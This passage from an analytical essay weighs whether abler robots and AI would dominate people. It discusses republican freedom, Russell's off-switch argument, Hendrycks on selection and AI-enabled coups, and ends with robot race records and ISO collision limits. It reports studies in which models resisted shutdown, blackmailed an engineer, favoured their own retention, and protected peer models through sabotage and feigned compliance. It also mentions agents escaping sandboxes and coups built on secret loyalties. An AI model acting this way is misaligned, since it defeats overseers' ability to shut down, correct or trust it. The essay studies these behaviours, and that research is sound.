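Luck therefore accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but argues against the first step, that people should want to be free, by comparing two imagined futures. In both, people use a superintelligence to transform themselves, become decadent and decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In the first future, the machine cannot act against human interests, and humanity goes on to destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the machine can act against those interests and stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though the machine dominates humanity.

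On this view, people should want "optimal" rather than maximal freedom, meaning as much as they can have while leaving room for a dominating party that would interfere only when this was right. Luck compares this with bringing up children. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents could not raise children entirely without domination unless the children gave up more important things, including good care and intimacy, so parents should choose the least dominating arrangement available. Luck infers only that domination is sometimes permissible, not that adults need a parent. Luck also does not claim that a friendly superintelligence would be good, and is not confident that it would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

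### What the reply costs Sparrow

The comparison with God weakens Sparrow's argument less than it first seems to. A consistent republican can accept the conclusion and hope that no such God exists. Luck's four comparisons also omit that people can decide whether to build a superintelligence but not whether God exists, and Sparrow's conclusion is about what people should build. Another difference is that God would have made us, while we would make the machine. Brecka (2025), in *Creatures and creators*, considers how the prospect of people creating a superintelligence bears on the importance of God's being a creator. If God's authority comes from having made us, a machine that we made would not have authority on that basis.

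The two futures are a stronger objection, because they show that a power people cannot control may be worth having when it protects others from them. In Luck's story the whole of humanity is in the wrong, so no human court would stop the attack. This answers a reply a republican could make, that courts and police can provide such protection without dominating anyone. Freedom from domination therefore cannot outweigh everything else. But Sparrow had already allowed that there might be circumstances in which people should accept the status of pets, and Luck's example is a vivid, though very unusual, case.

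Sparrow can no longer argue directly from the claim that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us to the conclusion that research should halt. If the loss of freedom is one harm among others, people have to consider it alongside what such a machine might do for them, such as curing diseases, and the chance that it would turn out unfriendly. That comparison may still favor halting research, but Sparrow has to make it. The claim that such a machine would be a master still stands, and Luck in effect agrees with it.

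Luck's own proposal also has a serious difficulty, because under optimal freedom the dominating party judges when interference is right. A child can grow up and leave home, and until then teachers, relatives and courts keep some watch on the parents. Humanity could not expect to leave in this way and would have nobody to appeal to. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, reply to Luck that being "rightly dominated" by a superintelligence is highly problematic if people understand how the machine works, and even more so if they don't.

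### Whether people could contest the machine's power

*Automatic Authorities* (2024) takes a position between Sparrow's and Luck's. It holds that whenever some people exercise power over others, even by using AI for noble ends, they face presumptive objections from individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination. They can answer these objections only if they use their power for good purposes, legitimately and with proper authority. Benevolence is then necessary but not enough, and the practical problem is whether people could have any real authority over a much more intelligent machine.

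In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) imagines that people give a superintelligence a limited role in government, and assesses the arrangement by six standards, including accountability, the ability to shut it down, and non-domination. It fails at least four. Rost thinks better institutions might fix two of the failures, the steady growth of the machine's role and the danger of relying on a single system. The other two, that citizens could not follow the machine's reasons and that it would dominate them, would need new political theory. When an ordinary institution dominates people, the usual republican remedy is to limit its mandate or replace its officials, but if the domination comes from the gap in ability itself, there is no faulty institution to reform.

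Rost compares this with a central bank. Most citizens cannot follow its models, but legislators can question its governor, look at inflation and change its mandate. If one of these checks fails, the others may still work. With a superintelligence, they would tend to fail together, because each depends on someone independently judging how well the machine is doing. A legal right to overrule the machine would help little if nobody could tell when to use it.

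Rost answers the charge that standards taken from democratic theory were bound to condemn a non-human ruler. Existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards, so the standards do not simply fail everything unfamiliar. This answer is fair, but another part of the argument is closer to circular. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer judge the system well enough for the usual checks to work, so it follows almost by definition that people could not contest such a system. Whether any real machine will get that far ahead, and whether other machines could help people keep judging it, are separate questions about the technical means of control.

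Pettit's latest account of popular control is about states, but it suggests another reason for concern. Critics object that a people strong enough to restrain its government could also oppress any individual citizen. Pettit replies that the people are more like a team of lifeguards than a ruling council. They have plans for a limited set of actions, such as voting a government out or challenging it in court, and none for persecuting a neighbour. This limit protects the neighbour, but it would leave the people poorly placed against a machine that could devise new plans, since the machine might do things that elections and lawsuits were not designed to handle.

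The same paper answers a rival account that would make kindness more important. The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the real evil is being ranked below another person. On this view, a powerful person who neither uses nor welcomes the power need not make anyone inferior. Pettit objects that goodwill would then solve Nora's problem in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, where her husband Torvald has legal power over her. If Torvald were entirely kind and even regretted his power, Nora would no longer be his inferior in Kolodny's sense, but she would still depend on his staying kind.

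Under Kolodny's theory, only individual human beings can be a person's superiors in the relevant sense, so a superintelligence that ruled everyone might not count as a superior, though its owners could. Pettit's theory is more useful for anyone worried about the machine's own power, because it can treat any agent as a possible master.

Other recent work argues that AI well short of superintelligence can dominate people. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already violates republican liberty by subjecting its users to arbitrary power, even where nobody interferes with them directly. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines people becoming "happy slaves" who let a far more intelligent AI choose their dinner, their partner and their vote because deciding is tiring. This is a different problem because the happy slaves hand over their decisions voluntarily. Pettit's theory condemns the result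 only if they can no longer take those decisions back.

The philosopher Queloz objected that others could use AI advisers fitted to one person's hopes and history to manipulate that person. Lang (2025) replies in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* that the proposed design should rule out interference by third parties if developers honour it. That condition concerns a republican, because a user who depends on the developer's choosing to honour a design is in the clerk's position.

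### A robot with an off switch

The case of the woman in her eighties who lives with a care robot is much easier. The robot can block her doorway on an icy morning, so it has the capacity to interfere with her going out. That choice matters, since Pettit counts freedom of movement among the basic liberties. But if she can switch the robot off from her chair, or return it to the shop and get another, she controls its power, so that power is not arbitrary. The robot does not dominate her, even if it is five times as strong as she is. Sparrow's argument does not apply here, because it covers only machines that nobody can restrain.

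However, the switch has to work in practice. The clerk can resign, but this doesn't free her from her boss's power if she couldn't then pay the rent. Similarly, a woman who switches off the robot while it is helping her out of the bath still needs help getting out. If returning it would mean moving into a nursing home, she has good reason to put up with a great deal. Pettit notes that infirmity can leave people open to domination by others. The more she would lose by using the switch, the less it protects her, and her loss depends more on whether a neighbour or a nurse would come than on how strong the robot is.

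It also matters who else can control the robot. Only an agent that knows it has the power to interfere can dominate someone, and it is doubtful that a machine that merely blocks doors to keep an old woman from falling qualifies. Her daughter, who can lock the front door from an app, clearly does, and so does a company that can change the robot's behaviour overnight with a software update. In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow accordingly worries less about robot masters than about old people losing social recognition and having to live with options shaped by other people's design choices.

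The remedies here are familiar. The law could require a switch that she can reach from the bath, give her the final say over who may change the robot's settings, and guarantee that a human carer would come if she turned the robot off. Such rules can work because a daughter and a company both have to obey a court. They would work less well if one company supplied nearly all the care robots in the country, because she could return her robot and receive another controlled by the same company.

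## The case that abler machines need not seek or hold power

Many AI researchers doubt that the masters Sparrow fears will ever exist. Some think a machine would not want to rule anyone, however able it became. Others say a robot is somebody's property, so any power it has belongs to its owner. If either group is right, premise 3 is doubtful, because something fairly reliable would keep superior robots from gaining the upper hand.

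### Intelligence without ambition

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that intelligent machines need not want power. LeCun had recently shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, but the goal itself has to come from elsewhere. In animals it came from natural selection, because creatures that made no effort to survive and breed left no descendants. Intelligence also helped our primate ancestors rise in the group and have more young, so people tend to assume that anything intelligent will want to be in charge. Machines didn't evolve this way, so they never needed a survival instinct, and their intelligence can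 serve whatever goals people set.

Elephants provide some evidence that intelligence alone does not create a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. The two sexes presumably differ little in intelligence, so something else must explain the fighting, and Zador and LeCun point to testosterone. This is a good reply to Warwick, who expected intelligent machines to farm people, because it explains why such a story comes naturally to primates like us and removes the main reason to believe it. Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* similarly argues that people picture intelligence as a potion that grants every wish and confuse it with a will to power.

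LeCun still holds this view. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every field, but that people "will still be their boss". He expects scientists to work with these machines as a PhD adviser works with students, some of whom are cleverer than the adviser. The comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because an adviser's authority comes from the university's rules and the student's wish for a degree. LeCun also notes that the student is supposed to become autonomous eventually.

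In October 2026 LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that recent incidents with rogue AI agents did not worry him either. In one, in July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. LeCun blamed poor oversight and badly built "sandboxes", the closed environments meant to contain such agents. Speaking in Seoul later in October, he called an AI takeover science fiction, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (Park, 2026). He added that today's AI isn't clever enough to control humanity, and that progress comes gradually in many different fields, so no superhuman machine will suddenly appear and take charge.

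These reasons are separate from the argument about motive, and weaker. LeCun says that today's AI mostly reproduces what people know, but he already makes an exception for mathematics and software, and the list of exceptions could grow. Gradual progress gives people time to react, but Minsky's experts thought that governments would also hand over control gradually.

### Wanting power for the sake of something else

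LeCun's explanation of the July incident helps his critics. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". If so, a task was enough to make them break out of their enclosure and into another company's computers, without any urge to dominate.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has a well-known example of how this can happen. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. It will deliver the coffee 95% of the time if it leaves its switch alone, and every time if it disables the switch. So even a robot with no fear of death would do better to disable the switch, unless something in its goal counts against doing so.

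The same reasoning covers more than survival. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) traces it from Steve Omohundro in 2008 through Bostrom to a mathematical treatment by Alex Turner and colleagues in 2021. Turner's result can be illustrated with a machine that can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. If someone picked its goal at random, each of the four outcomes would be equally likely to be the best one, so staying on would be the right choice for three goals out of four. If staying on led to a thousand possible outcomes instead of three, it would be the right choice almost every time.

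Real developers don't pick goals at random, and real machines don't find the best plan for every goal. So the mathematics supports a tendency, not a prediction about any particular robot. Thorstad's point about robbing banks also applies here, since a machine that also cared about people's wishes could see the advantage of disabling its off switch and still leave it alone.

In a public exchange in 2019, LeCun replied to Russell that competent engineers would notice such behaviour and add a term to the goal to rule it out. He still thinks so. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* describes his view that future systems will pursue set objectives inside built-in guardrails, and that careful engineering will make them about as safe as airliners. At an event that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he said that acting without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous.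 He wants machines that can predict the results of an action and plan how to reach a target. That should prevent many accidents. But a machine that predicts consequences well can also predict how being switched off would affect its target, so his design relies more on guardrails than today's chatbots do. Whether engineers can build a capable machine that reliably accepts shutdown is a separate technical question.

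### Hendrycks on selection

Zador and LeCun are right that machines have not gone through natural selection so far, but Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that they will in the future. Selection requires only variation, a way to pass traits on, and traits that affect how widely a variant spreads. Developers create these conditions when they produce many versions of a system, base new versions on old ones, and drop the versions that don't sell.

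Suppose two companies sell care robots. One company's robot encourages its owner to practise the stairs and ring her friends. The other does everything for her, and after a year she can't manage without it. Customers return the first robot more often, so the second company has more money to develop its next model, which also does everything for its owner. Neither company meant to give its robot power over people. Hendrycks expects competition among corporations and among armies to work the same way on a much larger scale, favouring systems that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. He also argues that selection tends to favour selfishness towards other species, so machines might cooperate with each other and still treat people badly.

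Which traits spread depends on who does the choosing. Over thousands of years, people have bred dogs that are much tamer than wolves, and most buyers want a machine that obeys. Hendrycks replies that the choosers are under pressure themselves. A general who insists on approving every shot may lose to one who doesn't, whatever either of them would prefer. This is plausible for armies but much less so for care robots, because a regulator could require every company to sell robots that encourage people to use the stairs. Machines could also spread without gaining power over people. Wheat covers a large part of the world's farmland because people find it useful, and farmers still control it.

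Hendrycks thinks the outcome can be changed, and he recommends shaping the motives of AI systems, limiting what they can do, and setting up institutions that reward cooperation. But his argument weakens the version of the sceptics' case in which machines stay harmless simply because nobody gives them a drive for power.

### What AI models do when they face shutdown

Since 2025, researchers have run several tests of whether AI models act to keep themselves running. In one, Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that the next request would trigger a shutdown. Some models interfered with the shutdown so that they could finish the problems.

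Other researchers suspected that the models resisted shutdown because they had been told both to finish the problems and to let the shutdown happen. They ran a similar test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When warned that a shutdown might come and told to comply, Gemini did so immediately in 84% of 1,000 runs. When the instructions made it clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the maths, it complied every time, even when told that a newer model would replace it. In its written reasoning, Gemini often treated the shutdown notice as part of the puzzle. Schlatter's team had also tried clearer instructions, with less success, but people on both sides now largely agree that the models were trying to finish a task and had no general wish to survive.

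They still disagree about how reassuring this is. The critics say that if one clear sentence removes the problem, the problem was an accident of wording. Others reply that obstructing a shutdown to finish some sums is exactly what Russell's coffee robot does. Nobody can write a clear sentence in advance for every unwelcome action that might help with a task.

Unclear instructions explain less well how models behaved in some fictional office scenarios that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in 2025. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their shutdown. In one variation, most of them did so even though they had no assigned goal to protect and the replacement system would have had the same aims.

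In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of blackmail by Anthropic's own models. They concluded that Claude's safety training, which was almost entirely chat, had not taught it how to behave when it could act by itself, and that in unfamiliar scenarios it fell back on the text it was first trained on, including much science fiction in which the AI behaves badly. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

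On a wider set of temptations, training on examples of an AI refusing cut the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%, while training on examples that also gave its ethical reasons cut it to about 3%. But the same researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on scenarios much like the test, misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from that training, even though it almost never blackmailed anyone.

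This finding partly weakens and partly supports Zador and LeCun's argument. Machines have no ancestors who fought for rank, but they can learn such behaviour from text written by humans, whose ancestors did. However, better stories can change behaviour that was learned from stories, which is roughly what one would expect if intelligence and motive are separate.

Migliarini and colleagues tried to measure self-preservation without asking models whether they want to survive, since safety training teaches them to answer no. They gave 23 models 1,000 invented decisions about whether to replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better. Each model faced each decision twice, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement. It showed bias if it favoured keeping the current system in the first role but replacing it in the second. A model that was merely cautious about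 upgrades would give the same answer both times and score zero.

Thirteen of the 23 models scored above 40%. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than two percentage points better, a difference small enough to explain away. Models brought up switching costs that nobody had mentioned when they played the old system, but dismissed the same costs when they played the new one. Six models faced a harder version in which the old system was a known security risk, and they still showed bias in 31% to 78% of cases.

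A sceptic could say that the models were only playing a role. The researchers partly address this by also having models judge the same cases as outsiders. The answers given as the new system mostly agreed with the outsiders' verdict, and the disagreement came mainly from answers given as the old system, which resisted replacement. The models could still have been acting, though, if they were imitating machines in films. The researchers themselves say that their scores measure choices, not the motives behind them.

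Another result is harder to attribute to the task a model was given. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that all eight models it evaluated, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect *another* model from shutdown, although no user had given them that goal. They made deliberate errors, disabled shutdown processes or pretended to go along with what people wanted. The rate reached 99% in some conditions. Models did this even for a partner they recognized as uncooperative, though more often for a friendly one. Human writing is also full of loyalty to colleagues, so imitation may explain this behavior too.

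*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) notes that when a model chooses to keep running in its test, this does not show that the model has a motive or an intention. That is correct, and it matters when deciding what to fix. Clearer instructions help if the model is trying to finish its math problems, and better training data help if it is imitating a villain from that data. The cause matters less to an engineer whose shutdown command has just failed, because the model is still running either way.

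All these tests used software in staged settings, and some of the models probably detected this. In Migliarini and colleagues' test, one reasoning model's bias fell from 33% to 20% when its instructions mentioned that it was being evaluated. A robot in a flat would also need a battery, a charging point and an unlocked door to get anywhere, and none of the tests included these physical requirements.

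### Robots as property

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who writes about AI ethics, thinks it is a mistake to picture people and robots as two parties. In her 2010 essay *Robots Should Be Slaves*, she argues that people design, make and own robots, and decide their goals either directly or by deciding how they will learn. By "slave" she meant an owned servant that is not a person, and she later regretted the word because it inevitably calls up the history of human slavery. She advises engineers not to build machines to which anyone would owe anything. Arvan's dilemma about wronging machine persons would then not arise.

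Bryson's practical worry is that people will blame robots for their manufacturers' failures. Suppose a care robot breaks a woman's wrist while helping her out of the bath. If people say that the robot made a bad decision, a manufacturer that skimped on testing escapes much of the blame. In 2017 Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant gave the same reason for not making machines legal persons. A company could set up a penniless robot "person" to take the blame, and a court would have no good way to punish the robot.

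On this view, a woman whose robot blocks her doorway should blame whoever configured it. LeCun takes much the same view of the Hugging Face incident. So does US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who, according to Forlini, called the incident the responsibility of OpenAI's management.

This seems right about blame, but someone can be answerable for a machine without being in control of it. OpenAI, for example, owned the agents that got out. Nearly four thousand years ago, Hammurabi's laws made a man pay if his ox killed someone and he had known that it gored people but had not covered its horns or tied it up. The law held the owner responsible because an ox does not always do what its owner wants.

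### Working animals

Kate Darling, a researcher on robot ethics, argues in *The New Breed* (2021) that people keep comparing robots with human beings when animals would be a better comparison. Oxen have pulled ploughs, horses have carried soldiers and pigeons have delivered messages. These animals sense the world and act on their own, and people value them because their abilities differ from ours. They have mostly added to what people can do. Societies have also had a long time to work out who pays when an animal hurts somebody.

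A big carthorse weighs about ten times as much as its driver and could easily kill him, yet horses have never gained the upper hand over people. Darling's comparison is therefore strong evidence that people can live and work beside stronger creatures without obeying them. It is much weaker evidence about more intelligent machines, because drivers can plan further ahead than horses, decide which horses breed, and talk to other drivers. Butler used horses and dogs to make the opposite point, with people in the animals' place and machines in charge.

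Horses also greatly affected relations *between people*. For centuries, armies with cavalry conquered neighbours who fought on foot, and police forces still use horses to move crowds. The riders gained a great deal from this, while the horses gained nothing. If robots are like working animals, we should expect some people to use them to get the upper hand over others. Darling has a similar worry about companies that could exploit people's attachment to their robots.

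### When the owner no longer needs anyone's help

Zador and LeCun similarly concede at the end of their article that armies of superintelligent robots might one day fight a third world war, but they say that the robots would remain under our command and we would have only ourselves to blame. The problem is that "our" covers both the commander and the people the robots are firing on.

Commanders have always depended on people who could refuse orders. In March 1917 soldiers in Petrograd fired on crowds of demonstrators, and the next day some of the same soldiers mutinied. Within the week the Tsar had abdicated. Rulers also depend on workers to pay taxes, produce food and run the trains, so a general strike can bring down a government. This dependence gives ordinary people some power over rulers who have far more guns. Obedient robots could weaken that power by doing the work of both soldiers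 and strikers.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. They describe three routes. A head of state or company chief could replace human staff with personally loyal AI systems, leaving nobody to object. Someone with access to the training process could give systems a secret loyalty, which might stay hidden until those systems were running much of an army. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, develop weapons or break into an opponent's computers. Those seizing power might not need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the other troops stood aside.

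Replacing soldiers with robots wouldn't immediately end people's power to refuse a ruler's orders, because robots need mechanics, who can refuse too. But a ruler whose army relied on a few thousand mechanics would have far fewer people to win over than one with half a million soldiers, and other robots might eventually do the repairs.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers and governments agree on rules under which AI systems refuse to help with a coup, that independent auditors look for secret loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the most powerful systems. The first proposal is hard to reconcile with Bryson's picture, because a robot soldier that refuses an illegal order is no longer simply its owner's instrument, and somebody has to decide which orders it may refuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's warning that reducing one danger can increase the other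 is also relevant, since a machine trained to disobey could do so at the wrong moment. Sharing access avoids this dilemma because rival owners can check one another, as Hobbes's kings did, but only if none of them gets far enough ahead to overpower the rest.

### Which part of the sceptical case survives

Zador and LeCun's central claim, that intelligence does not bring a wish for power with it, holds up well, and some of the best evidence comes from tests that alarm their critics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a fast version of xAI's Grok 4 did about equally well on a set of difficult science questions, scoring 83% and 86%. But on Migliarini and colleagues' test of resistance to replacement, Sonnet scored 3.5% and Grok 78%. Sonnet's low score is not entirely reassuring, because in another part of the study it agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, even some with weaker results. Still, two machines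 of similar ability behaved very differently, which makes it hard to believe Warwick's claim that a takeover is inevitable.

Machines can learn to seek power even if nobody intends them to. They can pick up the behaviour from a task, from their training text and perhaps from competition between their makers, so people have to train it out and then check that it has gone. Bryson is right that owners should be liable for the harm their robots do. But liability protects people only while courts and governments are stronger than the owners, and an owner with enough loyal robots might not have to pay.

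## How far robots exceed people physically, and how their force is limited

None of the models in those shutdown tests had a body. Under Premise 1, robots will be stronger, faster and tougher than people as well as more intelligent, and by late 2026 the physical part was only partly true. Industrial arms had been stronger than people for decades, and humanoids could outrun any human on a prepared course. But several of the fastest humanoids collapsed after finishing, and people had to carry some of them away.

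### Speed

On 19 April 2026 a humanoid from the Chinese phone maker Honor won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set the human record of 57:20 in March. The previous year's winning robot took 2:40:42, according to The Straits Times' *China's humanoid robot race showcases robotics strides* (2026), so the winning time fell by more than two-thirds in a year. One of Honor's engineers credited liquid cooling and long legs, which were 95 cm on a robot 169 cm tall. According to Live Science's *Humanoid robots have outpaced human runners in the half-marathon* (2026), Honor adapted the cooling system from its phones, and two small pumps push water past the joint motors, which get very hot over such a distance.

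The winning robot steered itself. Another Honor robot finished in 48:19 under remote control, but the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2 to encourage autonomy, which raised its time to about 57:59. People steered roughly 60% of the robots, down from all of them in 2025.

In August, Beijing hosted the second World Humanoid Robot Games. A robot called Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026). That is almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds, at an average speed of about 42 km/h. BGR's *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time* (2026) reports that robots also ran 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, against a human record of 43.03, and 1,500 metres in 2:21.64, against 3:26. BGR gives Tiangong Ultra's 100-metre time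 in 2025 as 21.50 seconds. Global Times gives that year's best time as "over 12 seconds", perhaps confusing it with the improvement of nearly 13 seconds.

Zhao Mingguo, a robotics researcher at Tsinghua University, told reporters at the half-marathon not to make too much of such comparisons, because cars are faster than people too. That is fair, but cars can't follow people up stairs. After the August games, Zhao Tongyang, who founded the robot company EngineAI, said in Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026) that people can no longer outrun or outfight robots, though the races support only his claim about running.

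### Strength

The strongest robots are industrial arms. The largest arm made by the Japanese company Fanuc lifts 2,300 kg, more than most cars weigh. Its base is fixed to a factory floor, so it cannot use that strength on anyone who stays out of its reach.

Humanoids are much weaker. Boston Dynamics says the working version of its Atlas humanoid, presented in January 2026, can lift at most 50 kg. Many fit adults can lift that much, and the strongest weightlifters have lifted more than 500 kg from the floor. A humanoid's individual joints can be stronger than a person's, though. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, lists a peak torque, or turning force, of about 360 newton-metres for the knee of its H1 humanoid, while a fit young man's knee produces roughly 200 to 300. Strong knees aren't enough for heavy lifting, because a humanoid holding a heavy box in front of it also has to avoid tipping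 forward, and its wrists and fingers are far weaker than its legs.

So a humanoid is not yet stronger than a strong person. But many people are weaker, and a humanoid is already much stronger than someone like a woman in her eighties who struggles with a 10 kg bag of potatoes.

### Toughness

The day before its winning run, Tiangong Ultra finished its semi-final in 8.86 seconds, then hit a wall, fell over and gave off sparks, according to Global Times' *Chinese humanoid robot Tiangong breaks 100m record again with 8.86-second sprint*. After the final, the robots collapsed one by one and some left on stretchers, according to Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026). A practice run had ended similarly. Landymore's *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (2026) describes a video in which a robot sprints into a padded wall, staggers backwards and lands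 so hard that its hip gives off sparks. Unitree's new sprinter, Superman, ran into an electrical box.

Robots also failed in slower events. Yicai reports that some collapsed when the starting pistol fired and others twitched while crossing obstacles. Tang Jian, technology chief of the centre that built Tiangong Ultra, gave today's humanoids 60 points out of 100 and said the other 40 depended mostly on stable control over long periods. Tang's assessment is more useful than the records because it comes from the winning side, which had reason to boast.

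The half-marathon tested endurance more directly. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that only six of about two dozen teams finished in 2025, that they all took more than two and a half hours, and that operators guided the robots throughout. The 2026 robots were clearly better but still needed a lot of help. Teams could change batteries at stations along the course. Some robots tripped over kerbs, some overheated and gave off smoke, and others veered off course when a buggy went past. The remote-controlled robot that ran 48:19 crashed into a barricade less than 200 metres from the finish, and people had to help it up. Li (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, reports that the rules let people assist autonomous robots in only four kinds of situation.

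About 12,000 people ran on the same day, without the battery changes that robots can need. People also cope better with minor damage, because a grazed knee heals on its own, whereas a robot with a cracked hip can't continue until someone replaces the part.

Robots are more likely than people to break down in any given hour, but the damage need not be permanent. A robot with a broken hip may be running again the same afternoon if a spare part is available, while an 85-year-old woman who breaks her hip may never walk unaided again.

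### From the track to the flat

A race is an unusually easy place for a robot to be fast, because the organisers choose the route and close it to other traffic. In Beijing, robots and human runners followed the same route in separate lanes for safety, according to the Belt and Road Portal. For its sprints, Tiangong Ultra found its position on a map instead of following the lines on the track. That works well on a fixed track, but a flat is less predictable because someone may move a chair, leave a slipper in the hall or spill water on the bathroom floor.

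Developers also design racing robots only for racing. Live Science describes the half-marathon winner as having simple blade-like appendages to reduce drag, so the robot that beats Kiplimo can't pick up a cup. The same article describes another Honor robot, intended as an assistant. It has five-fingered hands, weighs 80 kg and has a top speed of 4 km/h, a slow walk.

Even picking up a cup is hard for a robot. The August games included factory assembly and warehouse work as well as sport, and Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* concluded that humanoids needed much more development before they could work reliably in the real world. Gao Naixiang, an engineer at Unitree, told Yicai that robots at the games failed to grasp objects, misidentified targets and stopped mid-movement. They would make the same mistakes in a kitchen, where they might be handling a pan of hot soup.

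These failures matter a great deal for running a household, and the records exaggerate what robots can do in a home. The failures matter less for overpowering one frail person, because a robot doesn't have to be very capable to do that. To keep a woman who walks with a stick indoors, an 80 kg robot only needs to stand in the doorway without falling over, which humanoids could do long before 2026.

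### How hard a robot may hit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main rules for making robots safe to stand beside. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) explains that ISO treats safety as keeping risk at an acceptable level, usually by setting measurable limits on force, speed or energy. For contact between people and industrial robots, the limits come from a 2016 document, ISO/TS 15066. According to OEM Magazine (2025), the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporated that document, which had been separate.

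The method starts from the body part that the robot might hit and works back to a speed, as *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) sets out:

1. Treat the body part as a spring of stiffness *k*. If the greatest permitted force is *F*, the spring can absorb an energy of *F*²/2*k* before the force goes over the limit.
2. Assume that the robot and the body part move together after contact, so that all the energy of their approach goes into the spring. That energy is ½*μv*², where *v* is the speed at which they approach each other.
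3. Set the two energies equal and solve for the speed, which gives *v* = *F*/√(*μk*).

The symbol *μ* is the reduced mass, which combines the masses of the robot and the body part into one number: 1/*μ* = 1/*m*(robot) + 1/*m*(body). It is always smaller than either mass, because the lighter object gets pushed away, which softens the impact.

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reproduces the specification's values for the chest, which has an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre. A robot may press on the chest with a steady force of up to 140 newtons (N), about the weight of a 14 kg suitcase, and with up to 280 N during the first half-second of a blow.

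If a robot with an effective mass of 40 kg bumps into someone's chest, the reduced mass *μ* is 20 kg and the stiffness *k* is 25,000 newtons per metre, so the square root of *μk* is about 707. Dividing the force limit of 280 newtons by 707 gives a maximum permitted speed of 0.4 metres per second. The permitted collision energy is 1.6 joules, about what an apple gains in falling from head height. Tiangong Ultra averaged 29 times the permitted speed in the 100 metres. Because energy rises with the square of speed, a 40 kg robot moving at that pace would bring about 850 times the permitted energy to the collision.

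The result depends on how heavy the robot is and on whether the person can move away. ISO/TS 15066 lets engineers count half the mass of an arm's moving parts, plus whatever it is carrying. That makes sense for an arm on a fixed base, since the parts near the base hardly move. A walking humanoid has no fixed base, and nearly all of its mass can take part in a collision. If the person has a wall behind them, their chest can't recoil, so *μ* is simply the robot's mass and the lower limit of 140 N applies. The same formula then gives these top speeds:

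| Effective mass of the robot | Chest free to recoil | Chest pinned against a wall |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kg (a light arm) | 0.93 m/s | 0.44 m/s |
| 40 kg (the example above) | 0.40 m/s | 0.14 m/s |
| 80 kg (a whole walking humanoid) | 0.34 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

People normally walk at about 1.4 metres per second. A humanoid that walked into someone at that speed would go well over the limit, but it wouldn't necessarily hurt them badly. Much earlier work using crash-test measures found that a blow can fall well short of causing an injury. *Requirements for Safe Robots*, by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, reports that in simulations a lightweight arm moving at 1 metre per second caused no significant injury in blunt impacts. Making the arm's joints more flexible barely softened a hard blow.

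The limits have a weaker basis than their precision suggests. According to a project report published by the German accident insurer DGUV, they came from a literature survey, and nobody had checked them in experiments with people. Researchers have since applied pendulum blows and pinching loads to more than 100 volunteers and worked out new limits for all 29 body parts on ISO's list. The permitted speeds may therefore change even if the formula doesn't.

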